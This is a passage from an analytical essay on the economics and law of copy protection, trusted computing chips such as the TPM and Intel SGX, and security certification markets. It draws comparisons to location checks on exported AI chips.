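Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, or to distribute tools for doing so. Under the statute's definition, a measure qualifies if, in normal operation, users need the copyright owner's authority to get access through it. When film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for publishing DeCSS, the defence argued that CSS didn't qualify because its 40-bit cipher was too weak. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected that argument in August 2000, reasoning that it would limit the law's protection to measures that nobody could break, which don't need it.

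His reasoning makes sense as a reading of the statute, but it gives vendors less reason to build strong locks, because a publisher has the same right to sue if its lock is weak. The law also created legal risk for people who might have told buyers which locks were weak. In 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said that he had broken HDCP but would not publish the details, for fear of being prosecuted or sued when he travelled to the United States. In 2003 SunnComm threatened to sue Halderman, then a graduate student, for writing about the Shift key. It backed down within days, and two years later its software was on millions of Sony discs. In their paper, Halderman and Felten thank several lawyers and say that this kind of research seems to require legal help.

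Companies that weren't concerned with piracy also used the law. The printer maker Lexmark sold discounted toner cartridges to customers who agreed to return the empties only to Lexmark. A chip in the cartridge exchanged a code with the printer, which refused to work with refilled cartridges. Static Control Components sold refillers a chip that imitated Lexmark's. Lexmark sued under section 1201, arguing that the code controlled access to the copyrighted program inside the printer, and won a preliminary injunction in February 2003. An appeals court threw out the injunction in October 2004. The judges reasoned that the code did not control access to the program, because anyone who had bought the printer could read the program directly from its memory.

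Chamberlain made garage door openers whose radio code changed with each use, and it sued Skylink for selling a universal remote that worked with them. Changing the code was supposed to stop burglars from recording and replaying the signal, so the lock nominally protected the owner, but Chamberlain was using it to control which remote the owner could buy. In August 2004 another appeals court ruled for Skylink, holding that section 1201 applies only where circumvention has a reasonable connection to copyright infringement. A different appeals court rejected that requirement in 2010, so the limit isn't secure everywhere. Although Lexmark and Chamberlain both lost, the injunction against Static Control had stood for twenty months, a long time relative to a printer's useful life.

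### Did copy protection pay for itself?

DRM can cost a seller money by annoying paying customers. *Removal of restrictions can decrease music piracy* (Rice University, 2011) describes a model of this by Vernik, Purohit and Desai. In the model, restrictions make piracy harder but also make the legal product worse for people who never meant to copy it, so removing them can reduce piracy.

The music industry later made it possible to test how dropping DRM affects sales. In April 2007 EMI became the first of the four major labels to drop it from its whole digital catalogue, and the other three took until April 2009 to follow fully. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) uses monthly sales of 5,864 albums by 634 artists to compare the change in EMI's sales after April 2007 with the change at labels that still had DRM. The comparison controls for lasting differences between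 albums and for anything that affected all albums in a given month, such as a recession.

EMI's digital sales rose by about 10% relative to the others. The gain came from obscure albums. Sales of those that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years rose by 30%. For albums that had sold over a million, the estimate is too imprecise to be useful, ranging from a fall of about a third to a rise of almost a quarter. Zhang thinks unrestricted files helped people discover unfamiliar music by sharing it. As a check, Zhang looked at older albums that some EMI artists had with other labels, which were still under DRM. The obscure ones sold better too, as one would expect if listeners were discovering the artist.

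EMI was the only label to change its policy in April 2007, so anything else that happened to it at the time could distort the result. A private equity firm bought the company that year, and Apple sold the unlocked tracks at higher sound quality. Better sound should have helped hits as much as obscure albums, though, and it can't explain the rise at other labels. EMI's former head of digital operations also told Zhang that the company had seen an increase of about 10%. He said no form of DRM had ever been able to prevent flagrant piracy. On this evidence, music DRM was overbuilt even for the labels that demanded it.

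Computer games are a much better case for DRM. Many publishers use Denuvo, which ties each copy of a game to the buyer's computer until someone "cracks" it by publishing a version that works without the check. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on the Steam store between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely disclose sales, so he estimated them from the number of new user reviews and active players, as KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains. He found nothing about a game, such as its price or ratings, that predicted how fast hackers would crack it. If the timing is close to random, games cracked early can be fairly compared with those cracked late.

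According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), a game cracked in its first week lost about 20% of its total revenue, one cracked after six weeks lost 5%, and one cracked after twelve weeks lost almost nothing. KitGuru puts the loss in each week after a crack at about 19%. If that rate is constant, a loss of 5% of total revenue means about a quarter of the game's revenue (0.05 ÷ 0.19) was still to come at week six.

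For a game that would earn $10 million uncracked, a first-week crack costs $2 million. Protection that survives six weeks saves $1.5 million of this, and protection that survives twelve weeks saves nearly all of it, so lasting longer adds almost nothing. TechSpot reports that Denuvo protected about 15% of revenue on average across the games in the study.

These numbers count against any general claim that DRM is overbuilt. A publisher that expects $10 million in sales could reasonably pay several hundred thousand dollars for a few weeks of protection. But reviews are only a rough guide to sales, and the sample contains only games whose publishers had already decided Denuvo was worth buying. The extra revenue also overstates the benefit to society, because it is partly a transfer from players who would otherwise have paid nothing and because it leaves out any trouble Denuvo may cause on honest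 players' machines.

Volckmann saw "little justification" for keeping Denuvo longer than three months, as heise's *Games* quotes him. Publishers such as Square Enix do eventually remove it, but most take around a year, according to KitGuru. For the remaining roughly nine months the protection is excessive, although the publisher bears little of the burden.

Two differences explain why DRM worked for games and failed for music. Labels were selling the same songs on unprotected CDs, so protecting the downloads didn't keep any songs off file-sharing networks. A game protected by Denuvo has no unprotected edition to upload. Games also earn most of their money in the first weeks, so DRM that will certainly be cracked can still be worth buying if it lasts through most of that period.

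That has become less likely in 2026. Pirates now run a layer of software beneath Windows that sends Denuvo's checks the responses needed to pass them. Early this year they used it to bypass games on the day of release, as Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. Users have to switch off some of Windows' security features to run it. An anonymous hacker called voices38 offers conventional cracks that don't require this, and cracked the new game Pragmata in only a month, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026). Volckmann's average of 15% comes from years when the locks usually lasted longer, so it probably overstates the benefit to a publisher today.

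VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026) reports that Denuvo sued voices38 under section 1201 in September and asked the court to forbid the cracking of any future games. Voices38 replied on Reddit that everything would continue as normal. But a group known for hypervisor-based bypasses reportedly disbanded after a member mentioned the legal risk, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that by 28 November Denuvo's requests for information had not revealed who voices38 is.

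### When the owner of an AI chip is the suspect

A location check on an exported AI chip treats the chip's owner, who may also be the smuggler, as the attacker, just as copy protection treats the owner of a DVD player. Game publishers can accept copy protection such as Denuvo even if it fails after twelve weeks, but an export agency needs a location check to last much longer because a smuggled chip stays useful for years.

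In other respects the chip designer has an easier task. One decrypted film can supply everyone, whereas a chip with a faked location is still only one chip. NVIDIA also gives each chip its own secret, so extracting 40 of them should reveal nothing about the next one, unlike with HDCP. But a flaw in the chips' shared firmware, or a leak of the keys NVIDIA uses to vouch for its chips, could expose all of them at once, and a program that gets past the location check could spread as quickly as a game crack.

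Enforcement should be easier for chips too. Denuvo is chasing someone it knows only by a Discord ID, a Reddit account and seven Steam accounts. A datacenter has an address and a large electricity bill, and its owner usually wants to buy more chips. Smugglers can hide behind shell companies, but a suspicious inspector still has a site to visit. A fairly weak technical check could therefore achieve more on chips than an equally weak lock does on games.

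The Sony BMG case is most relevant if owners start removing the check. NVIDIA's current tool, which customers install themselves, is nothing like a rootkit. If many of them uninstalled it, regulators would want something harder to remove, and vendors would have a reason to supply software that resists the machine's administrators. Those administrators also have to keep intruders out and protect their customers' data, which is difficult on a machine they don't fully control. Moving the check into hardware, as proponents of trusted computing once suggested for DRM, would make it harder to remove but not necessarily easier to inspect.

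The largest difference is who notices when the product stops working. A game publisher that pays for Denuvo loses sales when it fails, so the publisher has both the information and the motive to drop it. EMI had both too, but the music industry still took years to give up DRM. A company that installs a location check to get permission to buy GPUs loses nothing if the check fails to stop smugglers. It would probably keep using a broken check as long as the regulator accepted the reports.

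## How security chips ship before their uses: the TPM and trusted computing

Copy protection kept failing because owners could take apart the software and players that held the keys. Meanwhile, PC makers were designing a chip to keep keys out of reach of any software on the machine. On 11 October 1999, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) to write a standard for it. Their press release, forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join* (Metzger, 1999), doesn't mention films or music. The companies wanted people to trust PCs enough to do business over the internet, and they promised computer owners "complete control" over the information on their machines.

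The chip became the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security component in PCs that stores keys and records what software the PC started. Manufacturers put it in hundreds of millions of computers, whose owners mostly used it to encrypt their disks or didn't use it at all. The chip can also prove to an outsider what a PC is running. That ability caused most of the early alarm, but its use stayed rare outside corporate networks until game publishers adopted it.

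### Chips without customers

IBM already sold PCs with a similar chip. *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002) describes it as basically a smart card on the motherboard, which saved companies the cost of separate cards and readers. TCPA published its specifications in early 2001, but two years later IBM was still the only company selling products that supported them, according to Tech Monitor.

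In April 2003 the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) took over the TCPA's work. *Trusted Computing Group Forms* (Fisher, 2003) reports that it invited all 200 TCPA members to join. Every TCPA member had held a veto, but only a few companies make the decisions in TCG, according to Tom's Hardware's *Staying In Control With Trusted Platform Modules*. TCG released version 1.2 of the TPM specification in November 2003.

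After that the chips spread quickly. The Trusted Computing Group's timeline lists a forecast of 20 million TPMs for 2006, when virtually every business PC from the top 20 vendors had one, and an estimate of nearly a billion by 2010. The 2010 figure looks high, and a trade group has reason to prefer high figures, but even a third of that would be a lot of chips when so few programs used them.

Manufacturers could afford to include a TPM because it cost them a few dollars at most, and large customers asked for it. In 2007 the US Department of Defense told its agencies to buy computers with a TPM where they could. A purchasing officer can check for the chip in a list of specifications, even if nobody uses it. Vendors tend to oversupply visible features like this.

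The software for using TPMs took much longer to arrive than the chips. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (2016) described TPMs as widely available but "rarely easy to access and use". TCG published TPM 2.0 in 2014 but did not complete its programming interfaces for it until 2020. Adoption was still "quite low" according to the Linux Plumbers Conference's *TPMs and the Linux Kernel* (2025), which attributes this to competing software from Intel and IBM and the lack of a standard key format.

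### How a TPM records what a computer runs

A TPM contains registers that each hold a hash, which is a short fingerprint of some data. Anyone can compute the hash of a program, but nobody knows how to make a different program with the same hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only ask the TPM to extend the register, which means joining the new hash to the old value and storing the hash of the result:

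new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the program)

When the PC starts, the register is at zero and a small piece of fixed code runs first. This code computes the hash of the rest of the firmware, extends the register with the hash, logs it and only then starts that firmware. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, and the boot loader does the same for the core of the operating system. *Remote Attestation* (2021) calls this a measured boot.

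Suppose an intruder has replaced the boot loader. The firmware is still genuine, so it records the replacement's hash before starting it. The malicious loader can extend the register with more hashes, but it can't remove its own, because only a restart clears the register. To reach the expected final value, the loader would have to find an input that turns the wrong hash into the right one, which would take far too long even with every computer in the world. The loader can rewrite the log, but then its hashes no longer produce the value in the register.

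As with NVIDIA's chips, a remote checker sends a fresh random number, which the TPM signs together with the register values. The PC returns the signature and the log. The checker verifies the signature and checks whether the log produces the signed values. It then compares the results with a public list of values for known software, as *Hardware-based Security for Virtual Trusted Platform Modules* (2013) explains.

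The TPM can't block a program. It only responds to requests, as Safford pointed out to critics who imagined it controlling the PC. Its records also cover only what the PC loaded, so if an intruder takes over a program that is already running, the program's recorded hash stays the same.

The same registers have a local use called sealing. The operating system can have the TPM lock a disk's encryption key to certain register values. The TPM then releases the key only when the registers hold those values again, so a thief who starts the PC with a different operating system cannot get the key.

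### Palladium and the fear of lock-in

In June 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a security system for the version of Windows then known as Longhorn. It later renamed the system the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB). A small second operating system called the nexus would run beside Windows, in memory that Windows couldn't read. Programs would move their most sensitive parts there, and a TPM would let outsiders verify those parts. The plan required new processors, chipsets and graphics chips.

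In *Cryptography and Competition Policy* (2003), Anderson identified Microsoft as the clearest winner from trusted computing. He doubted that record labels would profit, because weak DRM was already good enough for paid music services and file sharers could use the same hardware to keep the labels' saboteurs out of their networks. He wasn't convinced that companies would gain much either, because governments had found that strict technical controls on documents prevented more good things than bad.

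Anderson's argument starts from a result in software economics, that a company's existing customers are worth about as much to it as they would have to spend to switch. If they were worth more, a competitor could profitably pay them to switch, and if they were worth less, the company could raise its prices. Suppose that moving an employee from Microsoft Office to a free alternative costs $100 for retraining, $50 for installation and $150 for converting old files. Microsoft can then charge about $300. If encryption makes the files so hard to export that conversion costs $450, it can charge about $600. Anderson concluded that making it twice as hard to switch should double the value of Microsoft's software business.

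Some files might never move to another system. Anderson imagined a law firm whose clients send it documents that only named partners can open. To switch to Linux, the firm would have to ask every client for permission, including those it had fallen out with, so it would end up running both systems. Microsoft could also leave it to other companies to exclude its competitors. If Disney sold downloads for Windows but not Linux, Microsoft could tell the antitrust authorities that this was Disney's decision.

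Safford, who worked at IBM, had already replied to an earlier version of Anderson's critique. He argued that critics were confusing the chip with Palladium and with DRM, which he considered "stupid". The lists of approved hardware and revoked serial numbers they described didn't exist. The chip resisted attacks by software, but its designers hadn't tried to protect it from physical attacks by its owner, as a serious DRM system would have to. Owners could also turn it off or, on IBM's machines, unplug it. IBM had never recorded the unique keys that would let a chip prove its identity to third parties, "because no customers have asked for it".

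Microsoft (2003) answered that users would decide which nexus and which programs ran on their machines, and that existing software would work as before. But it confirmed that a program could require a licence or certificate to run, and that anyone building an equivalent for Linux would have to deal with Microsoft's patents.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought the technology could protect users but objected that it also gave outsiders power over users' machines. EFF (2003) warned that software companies could use that power to shut out competitors. Schoen (2005), a technologist at the group, suggested an "owner override" that would give the owner the final say over which policies the TPM enforced. This would keep disk encryption but remove the assurance to outsiders, which Disney might have paid for.

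Microsoft retreated because customers and software companies didn't want to rewrite their programs, its product manager Mario Juarez told CRN in May 2004, in *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage*. After headlines reported the project's death, he insisted that it was "alive and kicking", eWeek's *Microsoft* (2004) reported. He told Evers (2004), in *WinHEC*, that Microsoft was redesigning it so that existing programs would get some of the benefit.

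A year later IT World Canada reported that Longhorn would include only TPM support and a feature called secure startup, which became part of BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption. Schoen confirmed that Microsoft had dropped remote attestation from the release. Microsoft had meanwhile moved quickly to support a processor feature called No Execute, which blocks a common way of injecting malicious code into a running program. No Execute worked with many existing programs, so Microsoft didn't have to wait for developers to rewrite them.

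### Why disk encryption spread first

Like SSH, disk encryption doesn't depend on other companies adopting it. Ordinary encryption software needed a long passphrase, because a thief could move the disk to another machine and quickly guess a short one. The TPM keeps the key on the original machine, where Windows can enforce its password rules. Schoen thought the main benefit might be convenience, since users would hardly notice the encryption and so would be more likely to use it.

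He also warned that a skilled attacker could get the key from the hardware. In 2024 a researcher did this to an older Lenovo laptop in 43 seconds, using a microcontroller that cost about $10 to read the key as it travelled from the TPM to the processor. A PIN at start-up prevents this attack, but many companies don't require one. The encryption still protects the data from a thief who only wants to sell the laptop.

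Remote attestation is useful only if another party checks it. A hypothetical bank earns $50 a year from each online customer and would save $2 a year in fraud for each one whose PC it could check. If it requires attestation and a share *a* of its customers have a suitable PC, it saves 2*a* dollars per customer but loses 50(1 − *a*) in profit from the customers it turns away. It gains only if *a* exceeds 50/52, or about 96%. Making the check voluntary wouldn't help much, because fraudsters would say that their PCs had no TPM. No sensible bank would have demanded attestation in 2006, so customers had no reason to set it up.

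Even with a TPM in every PC, the checker needs a list of good hashes. Suppose a PC loads five programs at start-up and each exists in 20 versions. The register could then hold any of 20⁵, or 3.2 million, acceptable values. Using the log reduces the list to 100 hashes, but many companies make the programs, and each update adds another hash. The companies with the information would have been maintaining the list mostly for someone else's benefit. TCG was still revising its standard format for such lists in 2024.

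A company that manages its own laptops avoids most of this. As Cyberax (2025), a commenter on a Linux news site, explains in *Yes for DRM*, the company can record the hashes after a clean installation and later check that nothing has changed, but a stranger can't work out in advance what an arbitrary PC should report. BitLocker has the same advantage because it compares the PC only with its own earlier state. Lee-Thorp (2010) concluded in *Attestation in Trusted Computing* that TCG's version of attestation didn't give enough assurance about a running system and didn't scale well.

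Privacy was a further obstacle. Each TPM has a unique endorsement key, so a chip that signed everything with it would identify the PC to every website. TCG originally proposed that a trusted company, the privacy CA, check the endorsement key and certify a fresh key under a pseudonym. But the company could link all of a PC's pseudonyms, and it's unclear who would have paid for the service.

TPM 1.2 therefore included an alternative called direct anonymous attestation, which *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) classes as a group signature scheme. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, checks the chip once and gives it a credential for a secret number x. From then on the chip can prove that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. If a checker needs to recognise returning visitors, the chip turns the checker's name into a number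 b and calculates the pseudonym

N = bˣ

in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work back from N to x. The same checker gets the same N every time, but two checkers can't match their records because each has a different b. If x leaks from a broken chip, every checker can calculate the chip's pseudonym and reject it.

This was an elegant answer to the privacy objection, and TCG allowed more versions of it in TPM 2.0, but few services ever used it. A service that checks devices this way has to do extra work and learns less about its customers. WebAuthn, the standard for logging in to websites with a security key or phone, included a variant in 2019 and dropped it in 2021.

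### Windows 11, games and phones

TPM 2.0 became an international standard in 2015, though China had developed a rival. Microsoft required manufacturers to include TPM 2.0 in new Windows PCs from July 2016, and in June 2021 announced that Windows 11 would need it too. Many owners then discovered that their PC had a TPM the manufacturer had left switched off.

According to Hackaday's *Forced E-Waste PCs And The Case Of Windows 11's Trusted Platform* (2025), earlier versions of Windows ran on most existing PCs, though perhaps slowly. With Windows 11, a missing TPM could rule out a PC that was fast enough. Microsoft had a good security reason to require the chip, because it could then build on the TPM without planning for PCs that lacked one. It also earns a licence fee from most new PCs, and Windows 10 users who wanted free security updates had to think about replacing their machines before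 October 2025. It's hard to say how much each motive mattered.

The requirement made it much more practical to check PCs from outside, because nearly all Windows 11 machines suddenly had a TPM. According to a comment by excors (2025) in *Yes for DRM*, Riot Games, which makes the free online shooter Valorant, took advantage of this by applying its new rules to all players on Windows 11. On Windows 10 it applied them only to suspicious players, because a general rule would have shut out honest players with old PCs. Excors believed the rules had been in force for at least four years. In 2025 Activision required PC players of its new Call of Duty to have a TPM and Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved start-up software.

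A game publisher has much more to gain from attestation than the imaginary bank. A few cheaters can spoil a match for everyone in it, and banning them achieves little if they can return with a new free account. excors thinks Valorant uses the TPM mainly as a hardware ID that is hard to fake. Some cheats imitate a TPM in software, but they can't produce a signature that traces back to a real manufacturer. Cheaters can still get around each ban by buying a new plug-in TPM, but that makes cheating more expensive.

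This use depends more on the chip's identity than on its record of what the PC started, and privacy advocates had worried that the chip would be used to identify PCs. When Microsoft announced the Windows 11 requirement, secret club (2021) compared the endorsement key to the serial number that Intel had put in its Pentium III processors and dropped after protests. A pseudonym from direct anonymous attestation would be enough for a publisher to recognise a PC it had banned, and would stop publishers from comparing records, but they have no commercial reason to prefer it.

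Attestation became routine on phones. Google's Play Integrity service and Apple's App Attest let developers check whether a request comes from a genuine copy of their app, and Google also reports whether the phone runs an approved version of Android. Attestation was easier to deploy on phones than on PCs because Apple makes both the phone and its software, and Google decides which Android phones to certify, so neither needs to collect hashes from dozens of unrelated companies. Banks could therefore adopt attestation with little effort, and many of their apps now won't run on phones that fail the check.

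Google's checks can also exclude people who care more than most about security. GrapheneOS, a hardened version of Android, fails Google's stricter tests because Google hasn't certified it. Its developers have to ask banks and other app makers one at a time to accept its keys.

### How the predictions turned out

In 2003 Anderson warned that a version of Linux for trusted computing might need approval from many companies. GrapheneOS is in that position, so he was right about the mechanism, but it appeared on phones rather than the PCs he was writing about. His main prediction failed on PCs. The TPM didn't lock companies into Microsoft Office, and Linux runs on machines that have one. The record labels gave up DRM for downloads within six years. Streaming services use hardware to protect their best-quality video, but they rely on the graphics chip rather than the TPM.

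Safford and Microsoft were therefore right that the chip wouldn't take control of the PC, but some of their reassurances described business decisions that companies could reverse. IBM hadn't recorded endorsement keys because customers hadn't asked it to. By 2021, TPM makers were issuing certificates for these keys, as secret club noted. Safford advised privacy-conscious users to disable the endorsement key, but Windows 11 and the games built on it have made the chip much harder to do without.

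Anderson's best prediction was a more general one, that security features would serve whoever pays for them. His example was digital mobile phones, whose makers advertised better security for subscribers. The new phones were harder to clone, which saved the phone companies money, but criminals turned to stealing handsets, which cost subscribers more than before. Anderson went wrong by assuming that Microsoft's strong motive would be enough. Microsoft also needed thousands of software companies to rewrite their programs, and most of the profit from lock-in would have gone to Microsoft.

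### Intel withdraws SGX from PCs

Intel tried a different design in 2015 with Software Guard Extensions (SGX). A program can place its sensitive part in an enclave, an area of memory that the processor encrypts and that even the operating system can't read. The processor measures only the code in the enclave, so the correct hash is the same on every PC and the program's developer knows it in advance. Intel ran the checking service itself and protected privacy with a scheme related to direct anonymous attestation. SGX solved most of the technical problems that had held back the TPM, but it still needed someone willing to pay for it.

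Film studios were the best-known customers for SGX on consumer PCs. Ultra HD Blu-ray discs had stronger copy protection than earlier discs, and from 2017 a PC could officially play them only if its processor had SGX. CyberLink's PowerDVD kept the secret part of its player in an SGX enclave. PCs with AMD processors could not officially play the discs, and neither could Intel PCs with incompatible graphics hardware or screens.

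Intel left SGX out of the desktop processors it released in 2021 and the consumer chips that followed. CyberLink advised customers who wanted to watch their discs to stay with older processors. These customers had paid for the film, the drive and the player, but no contract obliged Intel to keep making a suitable chip. Few other PC owners noticed the loss.

Intel may have had technical reasons for dropping SGX from PCs. Researchers had broken SGX repeatedly, and in 2018 an attack called Foreshadow extracted the keys that processors used for attestation. But similar attacks threatened SGX on servers, and Intel expanded it there. In 2021 it raised the limit on protected memory from a few hundred megabytes to 512 gigabytes per processor in its largest server chips. Cloud companies could sell this protection as confidential computing to customers with valuable data. Hardly anyone chose a laptop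 because it could play Ultra HD discs, so Intel had little to gain from repairing SGX on PCs.

NVIDIA's AI chips are closer to the server case, because cloud customers already pay for confidential computing, which relies on the same kind of keys as a location check. If Congress lost interest in smuggling, NVIDIA would probably keep the keys and the maintenance tools, but it would have much less reason to keep asking foreign customers where their chips are.

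## How passing the audit replaces being secure: the compliance market

A certificate could in principle solve the lemons problem, because an expert would test the product for the buyer. But the vendor usually chooses and pays the expert, as AI developers do with most of their auditors, and many customers want only a document for their files.

Four standards illustrate the problem. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which licensed laboratories evaluate products such as smart cards and operating systems, and a government body certifies the result. FIPS 140 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores keys. US federal agencies may protect sensitive data only with validated modules. Visa and other card companies impose the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) on businesses that handle card numbers.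 SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over customer data.

### From the customer's demand to the certificate

Suppose a hospital's purchasing department asks a small company for a SOC 2 report before buying its scheduling software. The department can't test the software itself, and if something goes wrong later, it can use the report to show that it took care.

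The software company now has to choose an auditor. Say the contract would bring in $100,000 in profit before the cost of the audit. A thorough audit costs $40,000 and has a one in four chance of finding a problem that delays the sale so long that the hospital buys from another company. A quick audit costs $6,000 and finds nothing. If the hospital accepts either report, the company can expect to make $94,000 with the quick audit and $35,000 with the thorough one. It would choose the thorough audit only if it valued what it might learn at $59,000 or more, and it has less reason to do so because a leak of patients' records would mostly hurt the patients. If the hospital rejected quick reports, only the thorough audit would be worth buying.

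So a lot depends on whether customers can tell a good report from a bad one. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, some can, and they reject obvious templates. But the article also describes dozens of software firms that promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours. These firms can't sign SOC 2 reports because they aren't accountants, so some of them send their clients to networks of small accounting firms. An accounting firm that kept finding problems would presumably get fewer referrals. (The accountants quoted in the article sell slower and more expensive audits, so they have their own reasons to complain about the quick ones.)

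The next decision is what the audit covers. A SOC 2 report can address security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but many companies choose only some of these. The forum software company Discourse (2026), for example, has a report that covers only security, for one system, over the year to 31 May 2026. That is a reasonable choice, but a customer who sees only a SOC 2 badge on a website won't know what the report covers.

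The scope can also exclude the most likely attackers. When Microsoft obtained a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002, the evaluation assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed" group of users. A year earlier, the Code Red worm had infected more than 300,000 Windows servers over the internet. IBM's 4758 security module had the top FIPS 140 rating for its hardware, but in 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University showed how one dishonest bank employee could extract its keys. They attacked the module's banking software, which the validation didn't cover.

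Customers often see a certificate only as a yes or a no. Before Common Criteria, the US government graded systems under a scheme called the Orange Book, in which C2 was a common grade. A panellist quoted in the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) recalled that people thought a C2 rating "meant something, but it didn't". Some customers may not check that a certificate is real. The former chief executive of the datacenter company AiNet paid $1.8 million to settle a false-claims case in August, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian origin ex-CEO of AiNet pays USD 1.8 million to resolve case* (2026). The case concerned a falsified certificate for Tier IV, the highest grade of datacenter reliability.

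### Seals on untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. It was a nonprofit at first, but its income came from the companies it certified, as eWEEK pointed out. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman tested the seals against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked websites for spyware and spam. In a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

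Edelman (2006) attributes this to adverse selection. A seal does little for an honest, well-known shop but a lot for a dubious site, so dubious sites are more eager to apply. The certifier could turn them away, but Edelman argued that strict rules are unlikely when it is paid only for the certificates it issues.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both sets of figures could be true. If every rejected site was untrustworthy, about 17% of all applicants were (12% plus 5.4% of the remaining 88%), almost seven times the rate among sites without a seal. TRUSTe's screening would then have been useful, but its applicants would have been so much worse than other sites that a visitor would still have been wrong to treat the seal as a good sign.

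The comparison has a weakness, because TRUSTe certified privacy practices while SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware. A site could follow its published privacy policy and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. He found that the seals of BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, were a mildly good sign, so seals don't necessarily attract bad sites. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it promised.

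### Certified terminals and chips

British banks introduced chip and PIN cards in the 2000s, and shops bought terminals to read them. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson examined two popular terminals that had passed the card industry's tests. They found that someone with basic technical skills could collect card details and PINs from both. Most of the protections worked as intended, but the designers had combined them badly.

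The banks' trade association had called terminals of this kind "Common Criteria evaluated", but the government agency that ran the British scheme had not certified them, and nobody had to publish the evaluation reports. The manufacturer paid the laboratory that evaluated the terminals, and the banks that accepted the laboratory's findings could often blame the customer for losses, as they had with cash machines.

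*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces most of the banking industry's certification standards to the Ware report, written for the US Department of Defense in 1970. The task force behind that report wanted the authority responsible for the secrets to appoint the testers, who would examine the whole installation and re-examine it after any major change. In the payment industry, laboratories instead test separate components for the companies that sell them. Murdoch and colleagues argue that ignoring the Ware report's advice helps explain why flaws in certified banking systems weren't detected sooner. This is plausible for the terminals, where the flaw lay in how the parts fitted together, but a few well-chosen failures can't show how often certification works.

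Infineon's security chips had much stronger certificates, but evaluators missed serious flaws in them too. In October 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced a flaw called ROCA in the company's software for generating RSA keys. The software used a shortcut to generate keys faster, but this left a pattern in the keys that made them far easier to break. The flawed software had been in products with Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates since at least 2012, including TPMs, YubiKey 4 login keys and national identity cards. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought there might be a hundred or a thousand times more. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on roughly 760,000 identity cards.

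German Common Criteria certificates for such chips state that the evaluation doesn't rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. Infineon also kept its key-generation method secret, so outside experts couldn't find the flaw by reviewing the design. The researchers eventually found it by studying large numbers of generated keys.

Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab announced a second flaw, EUCLEAK, in September 2024. Infineon's chips varied slightly in how long they took on one step of creating a signature, so someone who measured their electromagnetic emissions could work out the secret key. The flaw affected YubiKey 5 devices with older firmware, and Roche believed it affected every Infineon security chip that used the same software library, including TPMs. An attacker would have to obtain the device, open it and use about €11,000 of equipment, so a YubiKey remained much safer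 than a password for almost everyone.

The library had been in use for 14 years and had passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of catching the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would have been under 2%. Either the laboratories' methods could rarely detect this kind of flaw or, more likely, later evaluations relied on earlier ones. Common Criteria allows laboratories to reuse results, which saves vendors money but means that a library covered by 80 certificates may have been tested far fewer than 80 times.

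### A suspect algorithm on the approved list

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't predict. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST published a list of approved random number generators that included Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. Dual_EC_DRBG was slow, and NIST kept it on the list even after two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed in 2007 that whoever chose the constants in the standard could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output.

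In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its BSAFE software library. That was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. RSA denied making a secret contract to put a generator it knew to be flawed into its products. But even a vendor unaware of a flaw could see that a large customer wanted this generator and that government approval made it easy to defend.

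The free encryption library OpenSSL also supported Dual_EC_DRBG because a paying sponsor asked for it. Its developers knew of the suspicions, and the standard let implementers generate their own constants, which would have removed the danger. But according to the OpenSSL team, a module had to use the published constants to get FIPS 140 validation.

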